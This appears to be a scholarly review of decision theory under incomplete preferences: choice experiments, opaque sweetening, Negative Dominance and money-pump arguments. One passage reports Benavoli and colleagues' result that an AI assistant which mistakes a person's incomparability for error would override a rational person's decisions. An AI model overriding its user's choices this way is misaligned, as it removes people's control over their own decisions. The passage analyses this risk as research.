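In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) look for evidence of incomplete preferences in contradictory choices. They analyse an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 investment decisions, dividing a budget among three assets that each paid out in a different state. Participants knew that one state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was divided between the other two. In a companion experiment, 168 people knew all three probabilities.

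Suppose someone buys portfolio X when they could afford Y, and later buys Y when they could afford X with money to spare. Dembo and colleagues argue that nobody who maximises a complete preference would do this, so they treat such a pair as a failure of completeness. A longer cycle of purchases that contains no such pair is compatible with a complete preference but not with a transitive one. Researchers can tell failures of completeness from failures of transitivity only if there are at least three assets.

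Of the 154 participants, 134 had at least one contradictory pair, and the median number was four. Only 25 had a longer cycle without such a pair. On this reading, incompleteness is much more common than intransitivity. But a careless click or a change of mind would produce the same contradictions, and they were small enough that reducing every budget by 3.6 percent would remove them all for the median participant.

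Contradictions were about as common when participants knew all the probabilities as when they did not. If gaps in belief were an important cause, one might expect more contradictions when the probabilities were unknown. But participants could partly avoid the problem by buying similar amounts of the two uncertain assets, as some did.

It is also hard to test directly whether someone is maximising an incomplete preference. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Ribeiro (2025) and Daniel Cajueiro consider the case where researchers cannot choose which menus they observe. Without completeness, the test becomes computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations.

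Choices reveal less about a person's preferences when those preferences may be incomplete. If they are complete, the chosen option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, but if they are incomplete, the choice shows only that nothing on the menu is better. When the person would never choose some option from a menu, something else on it must be better, but the researcher may not know what, and the possibilities multiply with every menu. A researcher who sees only one choice from each menu knows even less, because the person might have been equally willing to choose something else, and someone who ranked nothing could produce any pattern of choices. Ribeiro and Cajueiro offer methods for such partial data and use them to compare complete and incomplete preferences in three existing experiments.

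### Learning from forced comparisons

Benavoli and colleagues support their worry that a learning system will mistake reversals for irrationality with a proof about a rational person who has two utility functions. They assume that, when forced to choose between incomparable options, the person combines the two functions with a weight that varies randomly around some intended value. The probability of choosing x over y is then approximately

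Φ((tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|)),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's advantages over y on the two functions, t is the average weight on the first, τ is the standard deviation of that weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the weight on pay averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that it almost always lies between 0.4 and 0.7. For J1 against J2, Δ₁ is 3 and Δ₂ is −4, so the formula gives a probability of Φ(−0.15/0.35), or about 0.33, that the person takes J1 rather than J2. The person almost never takes J3 over either. To the learner, this person looks like someone with an exact weight of 0.55 who often makes mistakes.

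The usual model of mistakes assumes the same amount of noise for every pair, whereas here the noise grows with the conflict between the two functions. If J2 gained a tenth of a point on both scales, this person would always choose the improved job over the original, but someone who merely had trouble seeing small differences would often choose the original. Reversals that occur only when the options conflict are therefore better evidence of incomparability.

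Benavoli and colleagues apply the result to an artificial assistant that can act alone or let the person decide. If the assistant is certain about the person's utilities but thinks the person makes mistakes, it never gains by letting them decide. Forced comparisons could therefore lead it to override a rational person. If people can report incomparability and the assistant keeps their utility functions separate, letting a rational person decide is never worse than acting alone. The argument depends on the weight varying, because someone who always used the same weight would look fully rational. The learner would then miss the incomparability but would not mistake it for error.

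Drago and colleagues allow "incomparable" as an answer and point out that learning systems usually discard such answers. They assume that the answer reflects a real conflict between objectives rather than confusion, and that the number of objectives is known to the learner. Finding the smallest number of objectives that would explain a person's comparisons is computationally hard.

Their model makes "incomparable" more likely as one option's advantages over the other become more uneven across objectives. With simple values for its constants (1 for the effect of unevenness, 1 for the tendency to report indifference, and 0 for the tendency to report incomparability), the model gives "incomparable" a 97 percent probability for J1 and J2. For J2 and J3, the most likely answer, at 51 percent, is that J2 is better, but "incomparable" has a probability of 29 percent. This is awkward because J2 is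 better on both scales, though by more in free time than in pay.

### Welfare without precise preferences

Economists often measure people's welfare by their preferences, to avoid imposing a view of what is good for them. When someone's choices are inconsistent, many economists try to correct the mistakes and recover the preferences the person would have if rational, a method known as preference purification. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that this method fails for people with imprecise preferences, even if expected utility theory is right about what rationality requires.

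In one of Thoma's examples, someone looking for a flat chooses a small, tasteful one near work one day and a large, tacky one near the countryside the next. Each time they would pay an extra euro to get their choice. Even if rationality requires them to settle on a ranking, there may be no particular ranking they ought to settle on, because neither the theory nor their own desires may determine how much space is worth a longer commute. Until they do settle on one, it may be indeterminate which flat is better for them. Thoma denies that this is just indifference, because their attitudes may not fix the exact size at which a larger flat would become better. The fallacy is to infer from the fact that people ought to have precise preferences that their welfare can already be measured precisely.

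Attitudes to risk can be imprecise too. Many people prefer €250 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of €250 million, a 10 percent chance of €1.25 billion and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of €1.25 billion to an 11 percent chance of €250 million. Holding both preferences violates independence. A person could remove the conflict by being bolder in the first choice or more cautious in the second, and there may be no fact about which change would better reflect their attitude to risk.

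Adeney suggests that policymakers should give people whatever they choose most often. This is reasonable if reversals are mistakes in acting on a real preference. But if the person in the job example has a gap in their preferences between J1 and J2, choosing J2 two times in three does not make it better for them than J1. A welfare measure with an exact pay weight of 0.55 would still rank J2 higher, with a score of 5.9 to J1's 5.75.

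Thoma recommends approaches that allow welfare rankings to be incomplete, such as one by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. In their approach, X is better than Y for a person only if the person never chooses Y when X is available. By this standard, J1 and J2 are both better than J3, but neither is better than the other. A policymaker who needs a complete ranking could use an objective standard of welfare instead, but would then no longer defer entirely to what people want.

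## Choosing between lotteries whose outcomes are incomparable

Someone who cannot rank two holidays may still have to choose between gambles on them. Suppose a skiing holiday, A, and a beach holiday, B, are incomparable for that person, and remain so if $20 is added to either one, making it A+ or B+.

The person may take one of two closed boxes. An organiser tossed a fair coin to decide which holiday voucher went into which box, then added $20 to one of the boxes. The person knows which box has the extra $20 but not how the coin landed.

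| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | A | B |
| Sweetened box | B+ | A+ |

Caspar Hare introduced this problem, now known as opaque sweetening, in *Take the sugar* (2010). The holidays come from Ryan Doody's version in *Hard Choices Made Harder*. Philosophers agree that the person may take the sweetened box but disagree about whether the person must do so.

### Reasons to take the sweetened box

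Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism, which evaluates an option only by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Prospectism is in effect the stricter of the two rules for choosing with a set of utility functions. Under that rule, an option is permissible exactly when it comes first on at least one coherent way of filling in all the gaps in the person's preferences.

One completion may rank skiing far above the beach and another far below it, but every completion ranks A+ above A and B+ above B. So 0.5u(A+) + 0.5u(B+) is greater than 0.5u(A) + 0.5u(B) on every completion, and the person must take the sweetened box.

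Stochastic dominance gives the same answer without using utilities. Suppose one gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, while another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, point out that anyone who likes money should prefer the first, because it gives the same chances of larger sums. With outcomes of any kind, one gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. Both boxes give a 50 percent chance of something at least as good as A, but only the sweetened box gives any chance of something at least as good as A+. The same is true of B and B+, so the sweetened box stochastically dominates the other. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*,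 argues that people should use this principle even when some outcomes are incomparable.

Hare also compares the problem with a simpler one, in which a coin toss has determined which voucher is in a single box, and the person can take the box with or without $20. Obviously they should take the $20. These two options have the same possible outcomes, with the same probabilities, as the two boxes in the original problem. So if only outcomes and probabilities matter, the person should take the sweetened box there too.

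When the options are A+ and B, prospectism permits either. For such cases, Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, proposes choosing the option that comes first in the most completions. Three strict rankings of A+, A and B put A+ above A, and A+ comes first in two of them, so it is chosen. But the result depends on which other options we include. If we add B−, a beach holiday slightly worse than B, there are six rankings, and A+ and B each come first in three.

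### Reasons to think the plain box is permissible

The boxes contain A and B+ if the coin landed heads, and B and A+ if it landed tails. In either case, the person prefers neither item to the other, so they know in advance that they would not prefer the contents of the sweetened box if they could see inside both.

The principle behind this argument is called statewise maximality. A state is a way the world might be, such as the coin having landed heads. The principle permits a person not to prefer one gamble to another if there is no state in which they prefer the first gamble's outcome. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a version of it as a modest extension of ordinary dominance reasoning and reject prospectism for violating it. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends a similar constraint and argues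 that every theory then proposed for choosing with a set of functions violates it. She objects, in a passage Doody quotes, that these theories impose requirements that "transcend what we actually care about: the achievement of value".

Bales and colleagues respond to the one-box comparison by looking at each state separately. Taking the $20 gives the person something they prefer however the coin landed if there is one box, but never if there are two. They also consider uneven odds, where the skiing voucher goes into the sweetened box only if a die lands on six. Prospectism then permits taking the plain box, since some completions put skiing far enough ahead to justify giving up $20 for a better chance of it. In the one-box problem, the person should take the $20 whatever the odds. Bales and colleagues conclude that the one-box case gets its appeal from dominance, not from the probabilities.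 This is a fair point about that case, but it does little to weaken prospectism, because a much higher chance of skiing is a good reason to consider the plain box.

Hare also argues that the person should take the sweetened box because the $20 counts in its favour and nothing the person knows counts in favour of the plain one. Bales and colleagues reply with an example in which this reasoning gives the wrong answer. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. On heads, the casual voucher goes in the left-hand box, and the charity also adds a suit to each box. The person would value a suit together with the casual voucher far more than anything else on offer, and only the left-hand box can contain both. The person should therefore take the left-hand box,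 even though each box gives the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right-hand one has the dollar.

The example shows that one cannot always count reasons item by item. The example works because the value of the suit depends on which voucher comes with it. But the $20 is worth about the same with either holiday, so Hare's argument remains plausible in the original problem.

Hare also developed deferentialism, a theory that permits taking the plain box. It lets the person use a different completion in each state, for example one that favours skiing if the coin landed heads and one that favours the beach if it landed tails. A review of Hare's later book *The Limits of Kindness* applies the idea to a rescuer who would have no preference between saving one person in 3 hours and a different person in 2.5 hours. Deferentialism allows the rescuer to have no preference even when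 they do not know which person is where. This is harder to accept than the equivalent claim about holidays, because the faster rescue is certain to save someone sooner and the rescuer knows of nothing in favour of the slower one.

### Doody's impossibility results

Doody shows that the following four principles cannot all be true if preferences may have gaps.

- Swapping outcomes between equally likely states makes no difference.
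- A person should prefer an option whose outcome they prefer in every state.
- If a person prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, they should prefer X to Z.
- Statewise maximality.

The proof uses a swapped version of the plain box, which gives B on heads and A on tails. By the principle about swapping, the person is indifferent between the swapped box and the original. The sweetened box gives B+ on heads and A+ on tails, so it is better than the swapped box in every state. The person should therefore prefer the sweetened box to the original plain box, which contradicts statewise maximality.

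Doody thinks this result is of limited interest, because defenders of statewise maximality have a reason to reject the swapping principle. They think it matters which outcomes occur in the same state, since this determines what a person can know about how their options actually compare. Doody therefore proves a second result from principles that he thinks both camps will find harder to reject.

Suppose the person can pay $2.50 for the sweetened box, which leaves them with a holiday and $17.50. Or they can roll a die and get the plain box if it lands on 1, and the sweetened box for free otherwise. The table includes two other options that Doody uses in the proof.

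| | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2–6 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the sweetened box | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 |
| Plain box with $17 | A + $17 | A + $17 | B + $17 | B + $17 |
| Plain box with a 5/6 chance of $20.25 | A | A + $20.25 | B | B + $20.25 |
| Roll the die | A | B + $20 | B | A + $20 |

Rolling the die never gives a worse outcome than paying, and five times in six it gives a better one. It seems a person should at least be allowed to roll. But Doody's principles imply that they must prefer each option in the table to the one below it, and therefore must pay.

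His main new principle applies only when the outcomes are comparable in every state. Plain boxes with different sums of money meet this condition, since they give the same holiday as each other in each state. The principle requires indifference between two options if the probability-weighted gains from switching equal the probability-weighted losses. A 5/6 chance of $20.25 is worth about $16.88 to someone who values money in proportion to its amount, so this person prefers $17 for certain.

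The other two steps swap the holidays, which Doody justifies indirectly. He imagines a person who will get B on heads and A on tails. One button moves the skiing voucher from tails to heads, so that the person gets both holidays on heads and nothing on tails. They gain A in one state and lose it in an equally likely one, so if each holiday is worth the same with or without the other, they should be indifferent to pressing the button. A second button moves the beach voucher from heads to tails, and they should be indifferent to pressing it for the same reason. After both presses, the person gets A on heads and B on tails. If indifference is transitive, they should be indifferent between this and the original lottery, although neither press involved comparing A with B.

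Doody concludes that prospectists must explain how a person can be required to pay when rolling the die is never worse and probably better, and he makes a similar objection in *Parity, prospects, and predominance*. Prospectists can explain this by weighing the possible gains and losses. Compared with paying, rolling the die gives a 5/6 chance of an extra $2.50, an expected gain of about $2.08, and a 1/6 chance of missing out on $17.50, an expected loss of about $2.92. This loss comes with a change of holiday that makes the outcomes incomparable, but the change is equally likely to go in either direction. On this view, rolling the die seems never worse only because the comparison ignores a loss that comes with an incomparable change.

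Doody thinks that defenders of statewise maximality should reject transitivity instead. This is a serious drawback, because most decision theorists keep transitivity even when they give up completeness.

### Francis and Gustafsson's argument

Francis and Gustafsson first argue against the idea that a person may defer to what they would prefer with full information. Suppose one bet gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. With full information, the person would prefer one bet to the other, but beforehand they should be indifferent. Similarly, someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that one of the bets would turn out better than not betting, but refusing both may still be the only rational choice. People therefore cannot always adopt an attitude because they know they would have it with full information. Defenders of the plain box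 need to explain why a lack of preference is different.

One might argue that we choose between gambles to get outcomes we prefer, so states in which we prefer neither outcome should not affect the choice. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this argument would also justify a stronger principle: we should prefer one gamble to another if its outcome is preferred in some state and dispreferred in none. That principle leads to a cycle of preferences among three gambles with equally likely states.

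| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

G₁ and G₂ have comparable outcomes only in state 1, where G₁ is better, so the person should prefer G₁. For the same reason, they should prefer G₂ to G₃ because of state 2, and G₃ to G₁ because of state 3. These preferences form a cycle, even though all three gambles give a one-third chance of each of A, A+ and B. Bales and colleagues are sympathetic to a stronger form of their principle that would require these choices whenever the person was offered two of the gambles. The cycle undermines the most natural reason for accepting statewise maximality, but it doesn't refute the principle, which only permits the person to lack a preference.

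Francis and Gustafsson think a person should consider what favours each outcome, even when these considerations do not add up to an overall preference. In their example, someone chooses between two gambles. In both, a coin determines whether they become a lawyer or a poet, but one gamble adds $1 to the salary. Poetry is more fulfilling, but both gambles give the same chance of it. The only remaining difference is the extra dollar, so the person should choose the gamble that includes it.

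Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument relies on transitive preferences and the Sure-Thing Principle, which lets a person ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. They introduce a third outcome, C, that is worse than both A and B in every respect. In the holiday case, C could be a miserable trip. They also assume that a person is indifferent to swapping two outcomes between equally likely states if one outcome is at least as good as the other in every respect. The person is therefore indifferent to swapping A with C, or B with C.

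| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | A | B | C |
| H₂ | C | B | A |
| H₃ | B | C | A |
| H₄ | B | A | C |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in a swap between C and one of the better holidays. The person is therefore indifferent between each gamble and the next, and by transitivity between H₁ and H₄. Since H₁ and H₄ have the same outcome in state 3, the person must also be indifferent between them when that state is ruled out. The two gambles then differ only in a swap of A and B between two equally likely states. In the case of the boxes, the person is therefore indifferent between the plain box and its swapped version, and must prefer the sweetened box to both.

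Francis and Gustafsson say that the assumption about swaps applies only to fully comparable outcomes, where nobody had doubted it. This is their reply to the objection that the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The argument resembles Doody's about the two buttons, but it does not require the person to value each holiday independently of the other. Anyone who holds that the plain box is permissible must reject transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle or the indifference to swaps between comparable outcomes. Each of these seems harder to give up than statewise maximality.

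### Lederman's Negative Dominance

Harvey Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* presents a puzzle in which, unlike in opaque sweetening, it doesn't matter which prize comes with which side of the coin. Mira collects matchsticks and marbles. The pair (4, −2) stands for a trade in which she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and (0, 0) stands for keeping what she has. She always wants more of both, but (4, −2) and (−2, 4) are each incomparable to (0, 0). She values each good in proportion to its quantity and neither likes nor dislikes risk.

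Someone now offers her a coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4). On average she would gain one matchstick and one marble, since 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1 for each. She prefers (1, 1) to (0, 0), so if she values gambles at their averages, she prefers the coin toss to keeping what she has, even though she doesn't prefer either prize to keeping what she has.

This preference violates Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, as did the one in the example of the coin toss between better-paid law and music. Under this principle, someone who cares about gambles only because of their prizes can prefer one gamble to another only if they prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second. Lederman argues that without such a preference, nothing could explain why Mira wants the gamble. If she had no preference between any of (0, 0), (4, −2) and (−2, 4) when choosing directly among them, it would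 be odd if replacing the two trades with a coin toss between them made her choice clear.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that the conflict remains even if Mira uses averages only when a single good varies, as long as she also satisfies independence. This restriction answers the objection that averaging discards the information that in Mira's gamble each gain comes with a loss of the other good. A coin toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) also averages (1, 1), although its prizes are a clear gain and a clear loss.

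| Lottery, with equal chances of each outcome | Compared with (0, 0) |
|---|---|
| (4, 0), (−4, 0) | Indifferent |
| (0, 4), (0, −4) | Indifferent |
| (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | Indifferent |
| (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | Better |
| (−2, 4), (4, −2) | Better |

In each of the top two lotteries, only one good varies and the average is (0, 0), so Mira is indifferent between each lottery and (0, 0). The third lottery is an even mixture of the first two, so by independence she is indifferent between it and (0, 0) too. The fourth adds four marbles to (−4, 0) and four matchsticks to (0, −4), which makes it better than the third. Two of its outcomes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), have the same number of marbles, so she is indifferent between an even chance of them and their average, (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), have the same number of matchsticks, and their average is (4, −2).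 By independence, replacing each pair with its average makes the lottery no better or worse for her. This gives the original coin toss, so she must prefer the coin toss to (0, 0), which violates Negative Dominance.

Lederman shows that the result also holds if Mira is risk-averse or values each additional marble less than the last, and if a large enough gain in one good can make up for a loss in the other. The proof needs only a pair of opposite trades like these, with Mira having no preference about either. The result would not apply to someone whose preferences had gaps about trading marbles for matchsticks but never about the reverse, though it is hard to see why anyone's would.

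Some sets of utility functions do satisfy Negative Dominance. Lederman's example is the set of all functions that never decrease as either good increases. But this set includes functions with extreme aversion to risk, so an agent that used it could not even rank keeping what it has against a coin toss to gain a hundred matchsticks or lose one.

### A problem for statewise maximality

Negative Dominance is weaker than statewise maximality because it ignores states. In opaque sweetening, the sweetened box may contain A+, which the person prefers to the A that the plain box may contain, and Negative Dominance does not require these outcomes to occur in the same state. Someone can therefore accept Negative Dominance and still think that the person must take the sweetened box, as Lederman does.

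Mira's case also gives a new argument against statewise maximality. Suppose one gamble gives (−4, 0) on heads and (4, 0) on tails, and another gives (0, −2) on heads and (0, 4) on tails. The first varies only in matchsticks and averages (0, 0), while the second varies only in marbles and averages (0, 1). Mira should therefore prefer the second gamble. But switching from the first to the second changes her outcome by (4, −2) on heads and by (−4, 4) on tails, and she plausibly prefers neither change. Statewise maximality then permits her to take the first gamble, so it conflicts even with the ordinary treatment of gambles on a single good.

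Even more strangely, deferentialism permits Mira to decline a coin toss that gains her 100 marbles on heads and loses her one on tails. It lets her evaluate heads with a utility function that gives marbles a weight of 0.001 and tails with one that gives them a weight of 0.999. Relative to keeping what she has, the toss is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.999, or about −0.45.

### Giving up independence

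Lederman's alternative keeps Negative Dominance and replaces independence with weaker rules. If Mira can rank all the prizes of a gamble against each other, she values the gamble at its average. She therefore prefers the coin toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) to (0, 0). She need not prefer the toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) to (0, 0), because she can't rank those two prizes. She also obeys stochastic dominance. Lederman proves that these rules are consistent with Negative Dominance.

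Jeffrey Russell has shown that the usual definition of stochastic dominance does not work when some outcomes are incomparable. Suppose gamble A gives (2, 2) with a probability slightly above two thirds and (0, 0) otherwise, while gamble B gives an equal chance of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). For each of these outcomes, A gives at least as high a chance as B of something at least as good, so A dominates B under the usual definition. Yet A has nearly a one-third chance of (0, 0), which is worse than anything B can give. Lederman therefore says that one gamble dominates another only if we can divide both into portions of equal probability and pair each portion of one with a portion of the other, so that the dominating gamble has an outcome at least as good in every pair and a better one in at least one pair.

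The theory's main drawback is that independence fails in surprising ways. In the version Lederman uses for his proof, Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and each of the two single-good lotteries, but not between (0, 0) and an even mixture of them. She is also not indifferent between the improved four-outcome lottery and the coin toss produced by averaging its pairs.

Risk aversion, which economists have long known can cause violations of independence, does not explain these failures. Lederman's theory requires Mira to violate independence even though she is neutral about risk, whereas theories of risk aversion usually permit violations without requiring them. Lederman has no explanation for this and isn't convinced by his own theory. He also hasn't found a simple utility formula for it, and his rule about averages makes sense only when outcomes come in measurable quantities.

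### Giving up Negative Dominance

Defenders of independence can keep the multi-utility representation, but they must explain why Mira should want the coin toss when she wants neither prize. Schoenfield accused prospectists of an "expected-value fetish". Lederman agrees with Bader that the charge is unfair in opaque sweetening, where stochastic dominance alone requires taking the sweetened box. But he thinks a similar charge applies in Mira's case, because independence requires her to care about features of the whole gamble and not just its prizes.

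He offers a partial explanation for people who regard incomparability as vagueness. Perhaps one of two options is always better or they are equally good, but it is sometimes indeterminate which of these is the case. For example, if matchsticks have weight w and marbles have weight 1 − w, then (4, −2) is worth 6w − 2 and (−2, 4) is worth 4 − 6w. At least one of these is positive whatever w is, and their average is always 1. So it may be indeterminate which prize is better than what Mira has, even though it is determinate that at least one prize is better and that the gamble is better. People who think that options can be incomparable without any vagueness cannot use this explanation.

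Francis and Gustafsson argue that a preference for a gamble need not come from a preference for one of its prizes. Suppose a new employee can choose between a package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a coin toss between two other packages.

| Package | Salary | Days of holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Certain package | $160,000 | 35 |
| Coin toss, heads | $100,000 | 55 |
| Coin toss, tails | $200,000 | 5 |
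| Average of the coin toss | $150,000 | 30 |

The certain package is better than the average of the coin toss by $10,000 and five days, so an employee who values both salary and holiday in proportion to their amounts would presumably prefer it to the coin toss. But it is better than the package on heads only if the employee values a day of holiday at less than $3,000, and better than the package on tails only if the employee values a day at more than about $1,333. If the employee's range for the value of a day runs from $1,000 to $4,000, the certain package is incomparable to both the heads package and the tails package. Preferring it to the coin toss then violates Negative Dominance.

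The employee can explain this preference by pointing to the higher expected salary and the longer expected holiday. Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance wrongly gives importance to overall rankings of outcomes, beyond the considerations that produce those rankings. They call this an "overall-ranking fetish", and defenders of the principle likewise accuse their opponents of caring about the wrong thing.

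The example has the same structure as Mira's case, except that the certain option is now the attractive one. Negative Dominance implies that an employee who cares only about the prizes may not prefer the certain package. This is hard to believe, though a defender could repeat that nobody receives the average of a coin toss. A weaker version would permit people to have preferences that conform to Negative Dominance without requiring it. The salary example does not refute this version, because it shows only that the employee may prefer the certain package, not that they must. But Lederman notes that even the weaker version conflicts with independence if gambles on a single good are valued at their averages.

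### A reason to require completeness?

All of these principles are compatible if preferences are complete, but Lederman thinks the puzzle is only weak evidence that rational preferences must be complete. If Mira knew that neither a trade nor her present collection was better for her, and nothing else was at stake, it would be odd to insist that she prefer one or be indifferent. He therefore thinks preferences must be complete only if "better than" is complete too.

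He also doubts that problems about gambles reveal much about how outcomes compare. It is easy to say which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more and much harder to say which of two casino bets is, but this difficulty casts no doubt on the comparison between the bundles. Similarly, the value of gambles might follow untidy rules because some lives or careers are incomparable, but that wouldn't be evidence that all lives or careers can be ranked.

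## Money-pump arguments for completeness

A money pump is a series of trades through which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. In the 1955 example that introduced the idea, retold in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean has three contracts for a new professor: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays much more. But they prefer associate to assistant, and full to associate, because each step up in prestige costs only $500. The dean charges $20 per swap. After three swaps, the professor has paid $60 and is back to the original contract.

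Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational. For the argument to work, the agent must know all the offers in advance, since anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do. But a professor who foresaw the dean's offers would take the first swap and stop. Gustafsson therefore designs pumps that work on agents who look ahead, whether their preferences are cyclic or incomplete.

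### A pump that only permits a loss

Suppose someone holds a voucher for a skiing holiday, A, and can't rank it against a voucher for a beach holiday, B, even if either voucher loses $20 in value. A trader offers to swap A for B, and then B for A−, a skiing voucher worth $10 less than A. The person has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so they may accept both swaps. If they do, they end up with a worse skiing voucher than they started with.

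Ruth Chang suggested a case of this form in 1997. Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump, where a souring is a small worsening. The person's preferences don't require them to take the loss, because they may keep A at the start or keep B at the second offer. The trader can't count on a profit, since a person who stops at B has only exchanged one voucher for another.

If the person makes both swaps, Gustafsson thinks the mistake is giving up A. By the second offer A is gone, and taking A− instead of B doesn't go against any of their preferences. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person does afterwards, so giving up A is a mistake even if they would have kept B. A cautious person keeps A, because swapping it for B could lead to a loss and can't get them anything they prefer to A.

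This reasoning assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. Wlodek Rabinowicz questions this using the case of someone undecided between two complete rankings, the first with B above both skiing vouchers, A and A−, and the second with B below both. Swapping A for B is an improvement according to the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is an improvement according to the second, but making both swaps is a loss according to either. Gustafsson replies that a rule against the series gives no guidance unless it rules out a particular choice at some moment.

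### The forcing version

A cautious person avoids the simple pump, but Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump exploits that caution. The person again starts with A and knows that the trader will make up to four offers, stopping when the person accepts one.

| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A−: skiing, worth $10 less | Go on to offer 2 |
| 2 | A−−: skiing, worth $20 less | Go on to offer 3 |
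| 3 | B: beach | Go on to offer 4 |
| 4 | B−: beach, worth $10 less | Keep A: skiing |

To see what the person will do, we start from the last offer and work backwards.

- **Offer 4.** The person has no ranking of A and B−, so they might end up with either.
- **Offer 3.** Accepting gives B for certain, while refusing leads to A or B−. B− is worse than B, and the person doesn't prefer A to B. Refusing therefore risks a loss with no possible gain, and a cautious person accepts.
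- **Offer 2.** The person foresees that refusing would lead to B. They have no ranking of A−− and B, so they might accept or refuse.
- **Offer 1.** Accepting gives A−, while refusing leads to A−− or B. A−− is worse than A−, and the person doesn't prefer B to A−. Refusing again risks a loss with no possible gain, so they accept.

The person therefore pays $10 for a skiing holiday that they could have had for free by refusing four times. They cannot count on refusing each time, because they foresee that they would take the beach voucher at offer 3. If the gap would remain after more small losses, the trader can chain many such pumps together and get a large payment at the start.

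Working backwards often relies on the doubtful assumption that the person would still choose rationally, and trust themselves to do so, after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson avoids this assumption with a proof by contradiction. If the person could reach all four offers without an irrational choice, then refusing offer 3 would be irrational by the reasoning above, so they could not rationally reach offer 4. Repeating the argument for the first three offers, and then for the first two, shows that refusing offer 1 is irrational.

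### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists ten assumptions.

| Assumption | In ordinary words |
|---|---|
| Unexploitability | An agent that knows every offer in advance does not pay for what it could keep by refusing them all. |
| Preferential invulnerability | If preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. |
| Possibility of the pump | An agent with these preferences could face the four offers. |
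| Weak insensitivity to souring | At least one side of a gap can get slightly worse without closing the gap. |
| Symmetry of souring sensitivity | If one side can get slightly worse without closing the gap, so can the other. |
| Decision-tree separability | What it is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still reach. |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least where it can arrive without an irrational choice. |
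| Irrationality of single sourings | It is irrational to give up an option and then settle for a slightly worse version of it. |
| Rational decomposition | If an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational series of choices contains an irrational choice. |
| Future-choice independence | Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact does later. |

The last three assumptions, together with separability, support the principle of caution, which requires avoiding a branch with a possible loss and no possible gain. Someone who finds caution obvious can assume it directly and drop those three.

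Symmetry matters because the pump uses both a worse skiing voucher and a worse beach voucher. Gustafsson argues that a gap reflects some perplexity about how to compare two things, which should remain if either is made slightly worse. If instead any cut in the beach voucher made the person prefer skiing, they would keep A at offer 4. Refusing the first two offers could then lead to A or B but to nothing worse than A− or A−−, so they would refuse both and lose nothing. Such a lopsided gap is possible but would be odd for two holidays. Gustafsson also considers a gap between existing and never existing, where there may be no slightly worse way of never existing, but he sets it aside because nobody can face a choice that results in their never having existed.

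Caution is more controversial than it sounds, because it counts a loss as possible whenever the agent could reach it without choosing irrationally, even if the agent is certain that they won't. Someone who always settles hard choices in favour of the beach runs no obvious risk by swapping A for B in the simple pump, yet Caution requires them to keep A. Gustafsson accepts this, but thinks the objection would succeed only if it were irrational to abandon such a tie-breaking habit, and separability implies that it isn't.

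Much of the argument therefore depends on separability, which prevents the person from rejecting B− at offer 4 merely because they have already turned down B.

### An agent that remembers what it turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes that agents with incomplete preferences follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one they previously turned down. Later discussions call this policy the Caprice Rule, after a rule of Brian Weatherson's.

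In the simple pump, an agent that has swapped A for B will refuse A−. In the four-offer pump, an agent that reaches offer 4 has already turned down B, so it cannot take B− and keeps A. This means refusing offer 3 is no longer risky, and the agent may end up with either A or B. It can't accept A−− at offer 2, because it has already turned down A−. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to either A, which is better than A−, or B, which is not worse than A−. A cautious agent will now refuse offer 1 and pay nothing.

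Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. Suppose an agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It prefers Y to Z, but the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent has to take Z. If strict preference is transitive, Z is also worse than X. Everything the agent could get after turning down X was then worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned X down.

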